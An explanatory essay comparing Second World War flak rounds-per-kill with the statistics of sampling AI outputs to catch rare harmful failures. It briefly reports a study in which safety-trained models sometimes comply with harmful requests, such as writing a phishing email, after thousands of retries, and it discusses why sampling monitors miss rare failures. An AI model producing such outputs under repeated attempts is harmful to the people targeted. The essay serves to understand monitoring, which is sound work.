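# Flak rounds per kill and the sampling of AI outputs for rare failures

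## What is being compared?

Anti-aircraft fire in the Second World War and the search for rare failures in AI outputs both involve repeating an inexpensive attempt that has a very small chance of success. German and British guns fired thousands of shells for every aircraft they brought down. Similarly, an AI model that answers billions of messages may give a harmful answer only once in many thousands or millions, so anyone who checks a sample will probably read a great many harmless answers before finding a harmful one.

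The comparison is an analogy, and it may be a poor one. The same formula could describe both flak shells and AI answers even if they differ in every way that matters to the people who fire the shells or read the answers.

### A gun battery and a bomber

Heavy flak means large anti-aircraft guns that fired explosive shells at high-flying aircraft. The most common German type had a bore of 88 millimetres. Werrell (2005), in *Archie to SAM*, a history of ground-based air defence, says its standard models made up about 60% of Germany's heavy flak guns and fired a 20-pound shell to an effective ceiling of 26,000 feet. The shell could damage a bomber without hitting it, because it burst at altitude and threw out jagged fragments that tore through nearby aircraft (National Museum of the US Air Force, *Flak 36 88mm Multipurpose Gun*). The crew couldn't steer the shell after firing, so they had to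 aim at where the bomber would be some seconds later, and had to get its height right as well as its direction and distance.

Guns worked in groups called batteries. The Australian War Memorial's *Striking by Night* mentions batteries of four 88 mm guns, while Cartwright's *German 88mm Anti-aircraft Gun* (2024) gives six or eight as the usual number.

Rounds per kill is the number of shells fired over some period or campaign divided by the number of aircraft brought down. Werrell gives 16,000 for the standard 88 mm gun in 1944, though the origin of that figure needs separate examination. The per-round chance is the average probability that one shell brings down an aircraft. It equals one divided by rounds per kill, which here is 1/16,000, or 0.00625%.

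At the rate Werrell gives, 15 shells a minute per gun, four guns would have to fire continuously for almost four and a half hours to use 16,000 shells. Eight guns would take a little over two hours.

### A monitor and a stream of outputs

The other problem is sampling AI outputs to find rare failures. An output is one response from an AI model, and a failure is an output of a kind the developer never wants the model to produce. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent test requests to several models. One request asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. A model trained for safety will nearly always refuse, but it may comply if asked enough times. For some requests in the study, a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more attempts.

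The failure rate, *p*, is the share of outputs that show a given kind of failure. A monitor is a person or program that reads outputs and flags suspected failures. A monitor that cannot read every output reads a sample, but when *p* is small, a modest sample may contain no failures.

The total is large. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counted 2.627 billion messages a day in June 2025 on the consumer plans of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The number today is probably higher. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models had passed a billion active users, CTV News reported. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that people who had been using ChatGPT for six months sent 50% more messages a day than when they signed up.

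If each of those 2,627 million daily messages in June 2025 had led to one output, and one output in a million had been a failure of a particular kind, the model would have produced about 2,600 such failures a day. Yet a monitor that checked a thousand outputs at random would almost always have found none of them.

Programs can read on a larger scale than people can. Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations at random, took one message from each, and had automated classifiers sort the messages without any person seeing the text. They wanted to know what people use ChatGPT for, and common uses are much easier to find by sampling than rare failures.

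In the analogy, each output the monitor reads corresponds to one shell, finding a failure corresponds to shooting down an aircraft, and the failure rate corresponds to the chance that a single shell does so. This assumes, for now, that the monitor recognises every failure it reads.

### The chance of at least one success

Let *p* stand for the chance that a single attempt succeeds, whether the attempt is a shell or an inspected output. The chance that it does not succeed is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that two in a row come to nothing is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and the chance that all of *n* attempts come to nothing is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. In every other case there is at least one success. So

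chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

*Notes on Firing Theory* (Washburn, 2002), a set of teaching notes from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the more general version, in which each shot has its own chance of missing and these chances are multiplied together. Washburn adds that the same mathematics covers the detection of a target with sensors. It requires only that the event either happens or does not. This is the best justification for comparing guns with monitors, though a narrow one. Washburn says the all-or-nothing assumption is often unrealistic for weapons, since real targets suffer partial damage, but he keeps it because practically all analysis depends on it.

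When *p* is small there is a handier form. The natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is then very nearly −*p*, so (1 − *p*)^*n* is very nearly e^(−*np*), where e is the constant 2.718…, and

chance of at least one success ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*)

The product *np* is the expected number of successes in *n* attempts. The approximation depends only on this product, so it gives the same answer for a thousand attempts with a one-in-a-thousand chance each as for a million attempts with a one-in-a-million chance each.

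For the 88 mm gun, *p* is 1/16,000. Firing 16,000 shells makes *np* equal to 1, so the chance of at least one kill is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. (The exact formula differs from this approximation by about a thousandth of a percentage point.) Other numbers of shells give the following results.

| Rounds fired | Average number of kills (*np*) | Chance of at least one kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.1 | 10% |
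| 11,100 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 16,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 32,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 48,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 74,000 | 4.6 | 99% |

The third row is well below 100% because 16,000 shells per bomber is an average, and the number of bombers that any one batch of 16,000 brings down depends heavily on luck. Out of a hundred separate batches, about 37 would bring down nothing, another 37 or so would bring down one aircraft, 18 would bring down two, and 8 would bring down three or more. The total still comes to about a hundred aircraft.

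A battery needs only about 11,100 rounds for an even chance of a kill, well below the average, because a few very long waits pull the average up. Those long waits also mean that raising the chance from 63% to 95% takes three times as many rounds. A battery that has fired 16,000 rounds without a kill still has a 63% chance with the next 16,000, the same as it had at the start.

The formula also gives the chance that one battery would shoot down one passing bomber. The Australian War Memorial lists the gun's maximum range as 14,660 metres. Suppose, generously, that the gun could reach as far at bombing height as it could along the ground, and that a bomber flew straight over it at 200 miles an hour. The bomber would be in range for about five and a half minutes, and a battery of four guns could fire about 330 shells in that time. If each shell had a one in 16,000 chance of a kill, the battery's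 chance would be about 2%.

The average number of successes is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. In a footnote to their remark that rare failures are bound to occur at the scale on which people now use these models, Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. They write down the formula for the chance of at least one harmful output and approximate the answer as *np*, which is 1. But 1 is the average number of harmful outputs per day. The chance of at least one on any given day is 63%, just as for the 16,000 shells. This approximation works only when *np* is well below 1. Their broader point still holds, since the chance of at least one harmful output over a week at that rate is 99.9%.

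### What the ratio leaves unexplained

It is circular to say that the guns needed 16,000 rounds per kill because each round had a one in 16,000 chance of a kill. The one in 16,000 figure is the number of aircraft brought down divided by the number of shells fired, not the result of studying a single shell, so it restates the rounds per kill. Once *p* is known, the formula can be used to calculate how much the results will vary by luck and how much ammunition is needed for a given level of confidence, but it cannot explain why *p* was so small.

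An explanation has to derive *p* from something other than the count of shells. Washburn does this by starting with the probability that a shell kills the target when it misses by a given distance, then averaging over all the distances by which shells actually miss. In the simplest case, the target is equally likely to be anywhere in a large area *A*, and the weapon kills within a much smaller area *a*, so the chance of a kill per shot is *a*/*A*. (For shells that burst in the air, volumes replace areas.) Someone who had measured both quantities on a firing range could predict the rounds per kill before a battle, and the battle could prove the prediction wrong. Dividing shells by kills can't produce such a prediction, which requires a physical account of how far the fragments carried and how badly the shells were likely to miss.

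The ratio depends on how crews used their guns as well as on the shell. The US Navy's *Antiaircraft Action Summary* (1945) tabulates the same quantity for ships' guns under the name "rounds per bird". For the ordinary 5-inch shell, it rose from 252 in 1942 to 1,157 in 1944. The Navy attributed the general rise in its figures partly to harder targets and less accurate aiming in night attacks, but also to a doctrine of opening fire at extreme range and to more ships firing at each aircraft. If two ships fire at a bomber that one of them would have brought down alone, the rounds per kill go up and the average chance of a kill per round goes down, even if the gunners' aim is unchanged.

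A failure rate has the same limitation. It is the number of failures divided by the number of outputs, and it does not show why a model fails. It also depends on what people ask. If ten million new users arrive who want only recipes, the rate of dangerous answers falls even though the model has not changed. A historian of the war can look for totals of shells and aircraft after the event, but a monitor that has not yet found a failure has no value of *p* to put into the formula. It can only calculate how many outputs it would have to read for an assumed value of *p*.

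### Two assumptions

The simple form of the formula assumes that the chance is the same at every attempt and that the attempts are independent.

The first was plainly false from one day to the next over Germany and Austria. Werrell recounts that on 7 February 1945 the American Fifteenth Air Force sent 689 aircraft against Vienna and lost 25, 19 of them to flak. The next day it sent 470 bombers back and lost none. The first day was clear, which helped the gunners. The second was cloudier, and the bombers coordinated better and used electronic countermeasures against the defenders' radar more effectively.

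Despite such variation, the formula with an average *p* still gives very nearly the right answer if easy and hard shots are thoroughly mixed and remain independent, but not if they come in blocks. For example, if each shell has a one in 8,000 chance of a kill on half of all days, and no chance on the other half because of thick cloud, the average is still one in 16,000. But a battery that fires 16,000 shells on a single randomly chosen day has a 43% chance of at least one kill, instead of the 63% the formula gives.

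Attempts are not independent when they all share an error. In one of Washburn's basic models, a shot kills anything within a fixed radius, and its aiming error has a standard deviation equal to that radius. One such shot has a 39% chance of success, and four with separate errors have an 86% chance. If the whole error is instead in the estimate of where the target is, all four shots go to the same wrong place and the chance stays at 39%. Spreading the shots in a pattern recovers some of the loss, which is why much of firing theory concerns patterns.

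There is reason to doubt both assumptions for AI models too. Some requests may never lead to a failure while others lead to one quite often, and when thousands of people send nearly the same request, their outputs are hardly thousands of separate trials. Both assumptions therefore need testing against the record of the guns and measurements of AI models before the 63% or any other figure in the table can carry over from one to the other.

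## Why was each flak shell so unlikely to bring down a bomber?

A heavy flak shell had to burst very close to a bomber to bring it down. *Employment of German AAA* (1943), an article in the US War Department intelligence bulletin *Tactical and Technical Trends*, put the lethal radius of the 88 mm shell at about 30 feet (9 metres). The bomber might travel almost two kilometres while the shell was in the air.

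### From sighting to burst

The first task was to locate the aircraft in three dimensions. Operators tracked it through telescopes, which gave its compass direction and its angle above the horizon, but they also needed its height or distance. The U.S. War Department's *Antiaircraft Artillery* (1940), a gunnery manual, describes two ways to find this. One was a stereoscopic height finder with a four-metre base, which worked like a pair of eyes. The other used two observers at the ends of a measured baseline, who each measured the angle to the aircraft, and an instrument then calculated the height by trigonometry. If several aircraft were in view, the two observers might be watching different ones.

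The measurements went to the predictor, a mechanical aiming computer that Americans called a director. It calculated the aircraft's speed and direction from its changing position, multiplied the speed by the shell's time of flight, and added the result to the present position to get the future position. The time of flight depended on the distance to that future position, so the predictor had to solve for both together. It then sent each gun its direction, elevation and fuze setting over electric cables. The crew kept the gun and the fuze setter in line with these values by matching pointers on dials.

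Then the crew set the time fuze, loaded the shell and fired. An unexpected delay of one second at this stage could spoil the aim, since a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers 89 metres in that time. *German Mechanical Time Fuzes*, by the US Naval Technical Mission in Europe (USNTME), described a trend among German fuze designers to look for a way to set the fuze inside the gun barrel. Doing so would have almost eliminated the delay between setting and firing.

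Wind, air density and wear in the gun barrel all shifted where a shell burst. The War Department manual gives the example of a 13-second flight in which the shell leaves the gun slightly too slowly and meets a headwind of 22 miles an hour. If nobody corrected for these effects, the shell would burst about 100 metres short and 59 metres low. Batteries used weather reports and trial shots to correct for them, but any errors in that information carried over into the corrections.

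Fuzes varied as well. Some burned a train of powder, and the rate of burning depended on air pressure, temperature and the shell's spin. Kent and Zornig (1937), in *The Dispersion of and Dispersion Limits for the A.A. Fuze Mk III*, recommended limits on the scatter of one American type. Clockwork fuzes avoided those faults, but even a good fuze had little margin for error. A shell still moving at 300 metres a second as it neared the bomber would burst 30 metres out of place if its fuze was a tenth of a second early or late.

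The danger from a burst depended on its position as well as its distance from the aircraft. According to Tactical and Technical Trends' *German Antiaircraft Ceilings* (1943), a burst's main effect was forward, so a close burst above an aircraft was considerably less dangerous than one anywhere else around it. The War Department manual treats shells that burst beyond the target as ineffective.

### Predicting along a straight line

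The designers of American predictors assumed that the aircraft would fly straight and at constant speed, level or in a steady climb or descent, from the moment of measurement until the shell arrived. German predictors relied on a similar assumption. If an aircraft was already turning, the predictor extended its heading at that instant in a straight line.

The War Department defended the assumption of straight flight on statistical grounds. A pilot could turn left or right, climb or dive, speed up or slow down, and gunners had no reliable way to tell which he would do. Because opposite manoeuvres were about equally likely, predicting straight flight gave the smallest error in the long run. Bombers also had to fly straight near their objective to bomb accurately. But this prediction could still be wrong by far more than 9 metres.

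Suppose a bomber flies at 200 miles an hour and the shell takes 20 seconds to reach it. The bomber moves 1,790 metres in that time. An error of one mile an hour in its estimated speed puts the predicted point 9 metres from the bomber, a distance equal to the shell's lethal radius, and an error of ten miles an hour puts it 90 metres away. If the pilot changes heading by five degrees as the gun fires, the bomber ends up 156 metres from the predicted point, or about 310 metres if the pilot instead begins a gentle turn of one degree a second.

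The manual warned gunners to expect pilots to manoeuvre as soon as they saw the first burst. The bulletin taught Allied airmen to change course and height at intervals that matched the time the enemy needed to predict their position and get a shell there.

### The size of the errors

Even a bomber that flew straight was hard to hit, because the instruments measured its position and motion imperfectly. Kent (1938), in *The Probability of Hitting an Airplane as Dependent upon Errors*, used test records of American height finders and predictors to calculate the errors in a difficult case. The aircraft flies at 30,000 feet and about 300 miles an hour, and the shell takes 30 seconds to reach a point 13.7 kilometres from the gun. Kent gave the results as probable errors, the distances that half of all errors exceed. Multiplying a probable error by 1.48 gives the standard deviation, the more common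 measure of spread.

| Kent's difficult case | Probable error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, from the height finder | 780 m | 1,150 m |
| Vertical position, from the predictor | 160 m | 240 m |
| Sideways position, from the predictor | 200 m | 300 m |
| Ammunition, along the line of fire | under 70 m | under 100 m |
| Ammunition, across the line of fire | under 46 m | under 70 m |

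The height finder's error grew with the square of the distance, so it was much smaller at close range, about 70 metres for an aircraft 4.6 kilometres away. The predictor's error came from measuring how fast the aircraft moved across the sky. The probable error was about 10% of that angular speed in the better American models and nearly 17% in the worst.

By Kent's formula, a shell in this case had about a 1 in 13,400 chance of bursting inside a box 50 yards (46 metres) on each side around the aircraft. The War Department manual gives an example that leaves out errors of aim. A gun fires at a fixed point, and the bursts scatter around the centre of a target box measuring 20 by 15 by 18 yards. About 3% of shells burst inside it, although it has less than a twentieth of the volume of Kent's box. The manual's example has a much shorter flight, which explains some of the difference, but the table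 shows that the guns could put shells fairly near a chosen point and that most of the trouble lay in choosing the right one.

Better prediction alone would not have solved this at long range. A wrong distance measurement made the shell burst too near or too far. It also gave the predictor the wrong time of flight, so the predictor aimed too far ahead of the aircraft or not far enough. In an addendum, Kent calculated that a perfect predictor would only double the chance of a hit in the difficult case, because the height finder's error would remain. Halving the aircraft's height and the shell's time of flight, and cutting the aircraft's speed to a third, made a hit 144 times as likely.

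### A small lethal volume in a large cloud of bursts

A simple model relates these errors to each round's chance of destroying a bomber. Suppose the aim is correct on average, but each burst misses by a random amount along the line of fire, vertically, and sideways. The misses in each direction follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, with the same standard deviation *σ*. Suppose also that a shell destroys the bomber if, and only if, it bursts within a distance *R* of it.

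Bursts are then most densely packed at the bomber's own position, where the chance of a burst in any one cubic metre is 1/((2π)^1.5 *σ*³). The lethal sphere has a volume of (4/3)π*R*³. If *R* is much smaller than *σ*, the density hardly changes from one side of the sphere to the other, so multiplying the two gives

per-round chance ≈ (4/3)π*R*³ / ((2π)^1.5 *σ*³)

This is Washburn's ratio of a small lethal area to a large area of uncertainty, with volumes in place of areas. With illustrative values of *R* = 9 metres and *σ* = 150 metres, the lethal sphere holds about 3,050 cubic metres. The denominator is 53 million cubic metres, the volume of a cube 376 metres on each side. Dividing the first volume by the second gives a chance of about 1 in 17,400 per round.

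Both lengths are cubed, so small changes in either have large effects. The second column below uses 15 metres, the bulletin's approximate lethal radius for the German 105 mm shell.

| Burst error *σ* | Chance with *R* = 9 m | Chance with *R* = 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| 75 m | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 470 |
| 150 m | 1 in 17,400 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 300 m | 1 in 139,000 | 1 in 30,000 |

Halving the burst error makes a kill eight times as likely. Because the result is so sensitive to this error, the model gains little support from the fact that its 17,400 rounds per kill is close to the 16,000 Werrell gives for the 88 mm gun. A burst error 10% larger would have given 23,000, and the 150 metres used in the model is a round number that was not measured from German fire.

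The number is at least plausible. Halving every distance and the time of flight in Kent's difficult case puts the bomber at 15,000 feet and shrinks the standard deviations to about 290, 120 and 150 metres. The model depends on their product, so the right average is the geometric mean, about 170 metres. For a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour, it is about 130 metres. In the original case, at 30,000 feet, it is about 430 metres, and the model gives an 88 mm shell a chance of only 1 in 420,000. These figures come from American instruments of the 1930s, and German ones may have been better or worse.

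The lethal radius is less certain. The bulletin called its radii "necessarily approximate", and no real shell has a sharp boundary between lethal and harmless distances. Kent's *The Probability of Hitting Various Parts of an Airplane* (1939) criticised a similar boundary in American target practice. The US Army scored a burst as a hit if it would have put more than 0.16 fragments per square yard at the aircraft's position. Kent could find no authoritative source for the belief that that density would necessarily disable an aircraft.

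Kent counted fragments instead. An American 105 mm shell broke into about 980 pieces large enough to be dangerous, and Kent assumed that in thin air they stayed dangerous for 155 metres. The fragments spread out as they flew, so even close to the burst most would miss a target as small as a pilot. For an aircraft at 30,000 feet and 300 miles an hour, the chance that at least one fragment would hit an unarmoured pilot was about 1 in 17,000 per shell. For a 3-inch shell, which is a little smaller than an 88 mm one, it was 1 in 49,000.

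With the same aiming errors, the simple model would need a lethal radius of about 31 metres to match the 105 mm result. That is twice the bulletin's figure for the German shell of that size, and it makes success more than eight times as likely. Part of the gap is a matter of definition, since a wounded pilot does not always mean a lost bomber, and the rest reflects how little anyone knew about what fragments did to aircraft. Kent's results were still discouraging. At that height, a direct hit on the aircraft was about as likely as a fragment hitting the pilot, so Kent suggested smaller shells that exploded on contact.

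### Shells that missed together

The model gives an average chance over many shells, but a battery's guns fired together in salvos, and the shells in a salvo shared much of their error. The guns were all aimed using the same height, estimated speed and assumption about the bomber's course.

The War Department manual separates accidental errors, which scatter shells around their common centre, from systematic errors, which move that centre away from the target. Suppose the accidental errors have a standard deviation of 50 metres in each direction, and the systematic error, which all the shells in a salvo share, has one of 141 metres. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the total is still 150 metres and the average chance per round is still 1 in 17,400. But hardly any salvo has that chance, because each shell's chance is about 1 in 645 if the prediction is perfect and practically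 zero if it is 300 metres out. About 8% of predictions would fall within 100 metres of the bomber, and shells fired on those predictions would account for nearly 80% of the kills.

Firing faster did not correct an error that all the shells shared. To correct it, a battery had to see where its shells were bursting and adjust its aim, which worked well enough against a fixed point. The manual shows that averaging the positions of four bursts halves the uncertainty about their centre, and that halving it again takes twelve more. The battery had little time for this against a bomber. By the time the gun crew saw the first bursts, the aircraft had moved on and might have turned, and the next shells needed a new prediction with its own error.

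German gunners sometimes shared one aiming point among several batteries, which the bulletin calls a predicted concentration. A control room plotted the bombers' course and chose a point ahead of them, and each battery timed a salvo to burst there at the same moment. The bombers had to fly reasonably straight and level for about 90 seconds first. A good plot surrounded them with bursts, but because every battery relied on the same plot, a bad one made all their shells miss.

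### Formations and boxes of sky

The calculation so far assumes a single bomber. In a formation, a shell that misses its target may burst beside another aircraft. With *σ* at 150 metres, a bomber 100 metres from the target is 80% as likely to be hit as the target itself, because the cloud of bursts is much wider than the gap between them. At 300 metres, it is only 14% as likely. If ten other bombers fly 100 metres from the target, the expected number of kills per shell rises ninefold, to about 1 in 1,900.

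The bulletin's estimates point in the same direction. It put the most effective heights for heavy guns at 4,000 to 10,000 feet against single visible aircraft and 4,000 to 14,000 feet against formations. Werrell nevertheless lists tighter formations among the measures Allied airmen took against flak, even though packing bombers together might seem to help the gunners. A likely explanation is that a compact group passed over the guns more quickly, so the gunners had time to fire fewer shells at it.

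Bombers flew in close formations, which also casts doubt on the model's values. If the Germans had fired at these formations with a burst error of 150 metres, and every burst within 9 metres had destroyed a bomber, they should have needed far fewer than 16,000 rounds per kill. Their errors were probably larger for much of the firing, or many bombers survived close bursts. The National Museum of the US Air Force notes that American heavy bombers flew at the limits of the 88 mm gun's effective ceiling, which makes large errors likely.

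Gunners could also use barrage fire, which didn't require aiming at a particular aircraft. All the guns within range fired into a fixed box of sky, usually just short of where the gunners expected the bombers to release their bombs. If the box is one kilometre long, one kilometre wide and 300 metres deep, and the bursts are spread evenly through it, each shell's lethal sphere fills about 1/98,000 of the space. That fraction is the chance that one round brings down a single bomber inside the box. With twenty bombers in the box, the expected kills per shell rise to about 1 in 4,900.

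Gunners firing a barrage did not have to predict each aircraft's exact position, and small turns inside the box did not help the pilots. But the gunners aimed all the shells using one broad guess about the bombers' route and timing. If the bombers approached from another direction, or passed through before or after the shells burst, the whole barrage missed.

### A battery's three minutes

A battery of six guns, each firing 15 rounds a minute, would fire 270 rounds in three minutes. Three minutes is generous. According to the War Department manual, a bomber flying directly over a 3-inch gun at 250 miles an hour and 15,000 feet stays in range for two and a half minutes, and gunners would rarely get even that long.

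The battery fires 270 shells. At 16,000 rounds per kill, the expected number of kills is 270/16,000, or about 0.017. On average, the crew would bring down one bomber every 59 such engagements.

A shared prediction error barely changes one battery's chance of bringing down a bomber. With the illustrative values used above, 270 shells have a 1.5% chance of at least one kill if they are independent and a 1.4% chance if they all share one error. The difference is small because even a well-aimed battery would seldom have hit the same bomber twice. The difference grows as more shells depend on one estimate. For 2,700 shells, the chance is 14% if they are independent and about 9% if they all share the same error.

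Height reduced both the number of shells the guns could fire at a bomber and each shell's chance of bringing it down. The bulletin defines the effective ceiling as the greatest height at which guns could engage an aircraft for 20 seconds as it flew directly towards them at 300 miles an hour. For the 88 mm gun this was 26,250 feet. At that height, the six guns could fire only 30 shells in the 20 seconds, each with a below-average chance of success because of its long flight.

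Large numbers of guns partly made up for each shell's low chance of bringing down a bomber. Werrell counts 400 heavy guns among the defences of Hamburg. If all had been 88 mm guns in range of a raid for the same three minutes, they could have fired 18,000 shells and brought down about one bomber on average.

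## What do the wartime figures show, and what changed them?

In the two world wars, heavy anti-aircraft guns fired from a few hundred to 30,000 shells for each aircraft they brought down. Differences in equipment explain part of that range, and the rest comes from differences in the targets and in how each side counted its kills.

### The record

Most of the figures below come from Werrell. The US Navy compiled the two figures for American warships. The last two, for British guns firing at German V-1 flying bombs, come from Alexander's *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*, which draws on British archives. Many of the figures are, strictly speaking, rounds per claim, meaning shells fired for each aircraft the gunners believed they had destroyed.

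| Guns | Period | Rounds per kill or claim |
|---|---|---|
| German | 1915, then 1918 | 11,600, then 5,000 |
| French | 1916, then 1918 | 11,000, then 7,000 |
| Russian | 1916, then 1917 | 11,000, then 3,000 |
| British | 1917, then 1918 | 8,000, then 4,550 |
| American | three months of the First World War | 605 |
| British, at night | September 1940 | 30,000 |
| British, at night | October 1940 | 11,000 |
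| British, at night | January 1941 | 4,087 |
| German, all heavy flak | first 20 months of the Second World War | 2,800 |
| German, older 88 mm | 1944 | 16,000 |
| German, 128 mm | 1944 | 3,000 |
| US Navy 5-inch, ordinary shells | 1942–45 | 654 |
| US Navy 5-inch, proximity fuzes | 1943–45 | 340 |
| British 3.7-inch against V-1s, older fuzes and radar | 1944 | 600 |
| British 3.7-inch against V-1s, new fuzes and radar | 1944 | 100–150 |

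The First World War figures all improved as purpose-built guns, optical range-finders and mechanical time fuzes replaced improvised equipment. But the figures are rough, and the American one is based on only 17 aircraft. Another source, which Werrell cites in a note, gives 1,055 rounds per kill for the Americans, 1,800 for the British and 3,225 for the French. Its American figure is about 75% higher than the table's, while its British and French figures are less than half the table's, so the sources can't differ only because one counted kills more generously.

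British planners were more optimistic. While the British Expeditionary Force was in France at the start of the Second World War, they assumed that heavy guns would need 500 rounds to destroy each aircraft. They wanted enough ammunition to destroy 700 aircraft a month, which came to 350,000 rounds. That many shells would have brought down about 86 aircraft at the January 1941 rate and about 12 at the September 1940 rate. The planners' figure was also about a ninth of the 4,550 rounds per aircraft that Werrell gives for British guns in 1918.

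The origin of the German figures is less certain. Werrell cites several sources for the passage that contains them, including an American bombing survey report on flak from August 1945, the interrogation of German anti-aircraft chief Walter von Axthelm, and later histories. The figures probably reached print through material that American investigators gathered after the war. The 2,800 figure covers all heavy flak, while the 16,000 figure covers only the older 88 mm models, so the average for all heavy guns in 1944 was probably lower than 16,000. If one shell in ten had come from a 128 mm gun and the rest from older 88s, the average would have been about 11,200.

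### Radar and the night guns

British night fire improved more than sevenfold between September 1940 and January 1941. Air Marshal Sholto Douglas, then head of Fighter Command, wrote in The London Gazette (1948) that the guns' night performance soon passed the daylight standard of 1918. Werrell's figures are consistent with this, at 4,087 rounds per claim in January 1941 against 4,550 in 1918. Douglas linked the improvement to the arrival of radar.

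Before radar, the gunners often had no good way to locate a bomber in the dark. Douglas reported in The London Gazette that, unless visibility was good, they relied on searchlights aimed by sound locators, on sound locators with some rudimentary radar, or on sound alone. Sound from a bomber five kilometres away takes about 15 seconds to arrive, and at 200 miles an hour the bomber covers 1.3 kilometres in that time. Searchlights were effective only at the beginning of the night offensive, when the Germans flew at 12,000 feet or lower (The London Gazette).

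Gun-laying radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes, so it measures distance directly and works in the dark. The predictor still had to assume that the bomber would fly straight.

Radar may not explain the whole improvement. The first sets reached the guns only in October 1940, yet rounds per claim fell by almost two-thirds that month. Gunners may also have wasted fewer shells on aircraft they could not locate. An official British letter of the period, *Draft Reply to Sir Auckland Geddes' Letter*, conceded that methods of firing at unseen targets had until recently shown "little promise of material results", but defended them for their effect on morale.

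An average that mixes aimed and blind fire can change a great deal without any change in marksmanship. Suppose half of a command's shells are aimed and each have a one in 4,000 chance of a kill, while the other half are fired blind and each have a one in 100,000 chance. The average is about 7,700 rounds per kill. If the command stops firing blind, the average falls to 4,000. The British figure of 30,000 rounds per kill in September 1940 may reflect when they chose to fire as much as how well they aimed.

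Better crews are an unlikely explanation. General Frederick Pile, who led Anti-Aircraft Command, complained in The London Gazette that his conscripts were of lower quality than those of other arms. Night practice was also unrealistic, because the aircraft taking part had to fly with their navigation lights on (The London Gazette (1947)).

### Why the older German guns did so badly in 1944

German flak units began to receive gun-laying radar in 1941, but their older 88 mm guns still needed 16,000 rounds per kill in 1944. Several things had changed since the first 20 months of the war, and the figures don't separate their effects.

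The first factor is bombing height. Werrell lists higher bombing altitudes among the Allied countermeasures to flak. Under the error model based on Kent's measurements, doubling both the bomber's height and the shell's time of flight makes a kill about 16 times less likely. The rise from 2,800 to 16,000 rounds per kill is less than sixfold, so a smaller increase in height could account for all of it.

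The 128 mm gun was more effective against high-flying bombers than the 88 mm. It used four times as much powder, and its shell was nearly three times as heavy and arrived in a third of the time. A bomber in a steady turn strays from a straight course by a distance that grows with the square of the time, so in a third of the time it strays only a ninth as far. But the gun was not the only reason for the fivefold difference in rounds per kill, because Germany's best flak crews manned the railway-mounted 128s.

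Elsewhere the crews got worse. From 1943 the German army took many of the fitter men, and flak units replaced them with factory workers, boys, old men, women, foreigners and prisoners of war. Civilians and auxiliaries made up 29% of flak personnel in November 1944 and 44% in April 1945. Much of this change came too late to explain the average for 1944. British experience also suggests that better equipment could outweigh the effect of weaker recruits.

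Ammunition shortages are a weaker explanation than they seem. They forced the Germans to restrict their firing in early 1944. A battery with fewer shells brings down fewer aircraft, but it may fire fewer rounds per kill if it saves them for the best targets. The shortages did directly raise the number of rounds per kill in one way, because the Germans filled some shells with inert material.

The Allies also disrupted German radar. In July 1943, over Hamburg, British bombers first dropped strips of aluminium foil, which the British called window and the Americans called chaff. The strips reflected radar pulses and filled the German screens with false echoes. From October 1943 the bombers also carried a transmitter called carpet, which jammed the radar with radio noise. Gunners could still aim by eye on a clear day, so the effect of both depended on the weather.

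American sources estimate that chaff and jamming reduced flak's effectiveness by between a quarter and two-thirds, while German sources put the loss at three-quarters. Werrell thinks a quarter is probably nearest the truth overall. That loss would raise rounds per kill by a third, from 2,800 to only about 3,700. Even the German estimate would raise the figure only to 11,200, so chaff and jamming can't account for the whole change unless they did more harm than either side believed.

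Some German improvements reduced the number of rounds needed per kill. By German estimates, incendiary shells tripled effectiveness. In late 1944 the Germans also introduced double fuzes, which combined a time fuze with a contact fuze. A shell with only a time fuze could pass through a bomber without exploding if the set time had not run out. Werrell reports that double fuzes made the 88 mm gun five times as effective, the 105 mm three times and the 128 mm twice. The larger guns probably gained less from exploding on a direct hit because their shells could already destroy aircraft from farther away. The new fuzes came too late to help the 88 for most of 1944.

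### What the proximity fuze removed

With a time fuze, any error in the measured range, the calculated time of flight, the setting or the fuze's own timing moved the burst along the shell's path. Pile reported in The London Gazette (1947) that early automatic fuze setters raised the 3.7-inch gun's rate of fire by about 50%, and that later ones raised it by more than 250% and set the fuze much more accurately. But the setters could not correct an error in the measured range.

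The proximity fuze made the setting unnecessary. According to the US Navy, the shell contained a miniature radio transmitter and receiver with its own power supply. Radio waves reflected from the aircraft came back at a slightly different frequency because the shell was moving towards it. The outgoing and returning waves combined to make a ripple in the signal. The fuze amplified the ripple, which triggered an electronic switch and set off the detonator. The cruiser USS *Helena* had the first success with the fuze on 5 January 1943, against a Japanese dive bomber off Guadalcanal.

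In the simple model of bursts scattered around a bomber, the ideal gain is easy to calculate. Suppose the fuze never fails, and bursts the shell whenever it passes within the lethal radius *R* of the aircraft. An error along the line of fire then makes no difference, because the shell will burst when it gets there. The shell's path only has to pass through a circle of radius *R* around the bomber. If the sideways and vertical errors each have a standard deviation of *σ*,

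per-round chance = 1 − e^(−*R*²/(2*σ*²)) ≈ *R*²/(2*σ*²)

With *R* at 9 metres and *σ* at 150 metres, each shell has an 81/45,000 chance of destroying the bomber, or about 1 in 560. The chance with a time fuze was 1 in 17,400, so the new fuze makes each shell about 31 times as likely to destroy the bomber.

Dividing one formula by the other shows where the 31 comes from. The sideways and vertical errors cancel, which leaves

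gain ≈ 1.88 × (error along the line of fire) / *R*

The fuze is therefore most valuable when gunners know the range badly and the shell has to burst very close.

### Why the recorded gain was smaller

Wartime estimates of the gain from proximity fuzes are all far below a factor of 31. The US Navy's analysts put proximity fuzes at about three times as effective as time fuzes. Werrell gives a factor of about five against flying bombs. A postwar American study calculated that German flak would have been 3.4 times as effective with proximity fuzes, enough to make B-17 operations very hazardous and B-24 operations impractical.

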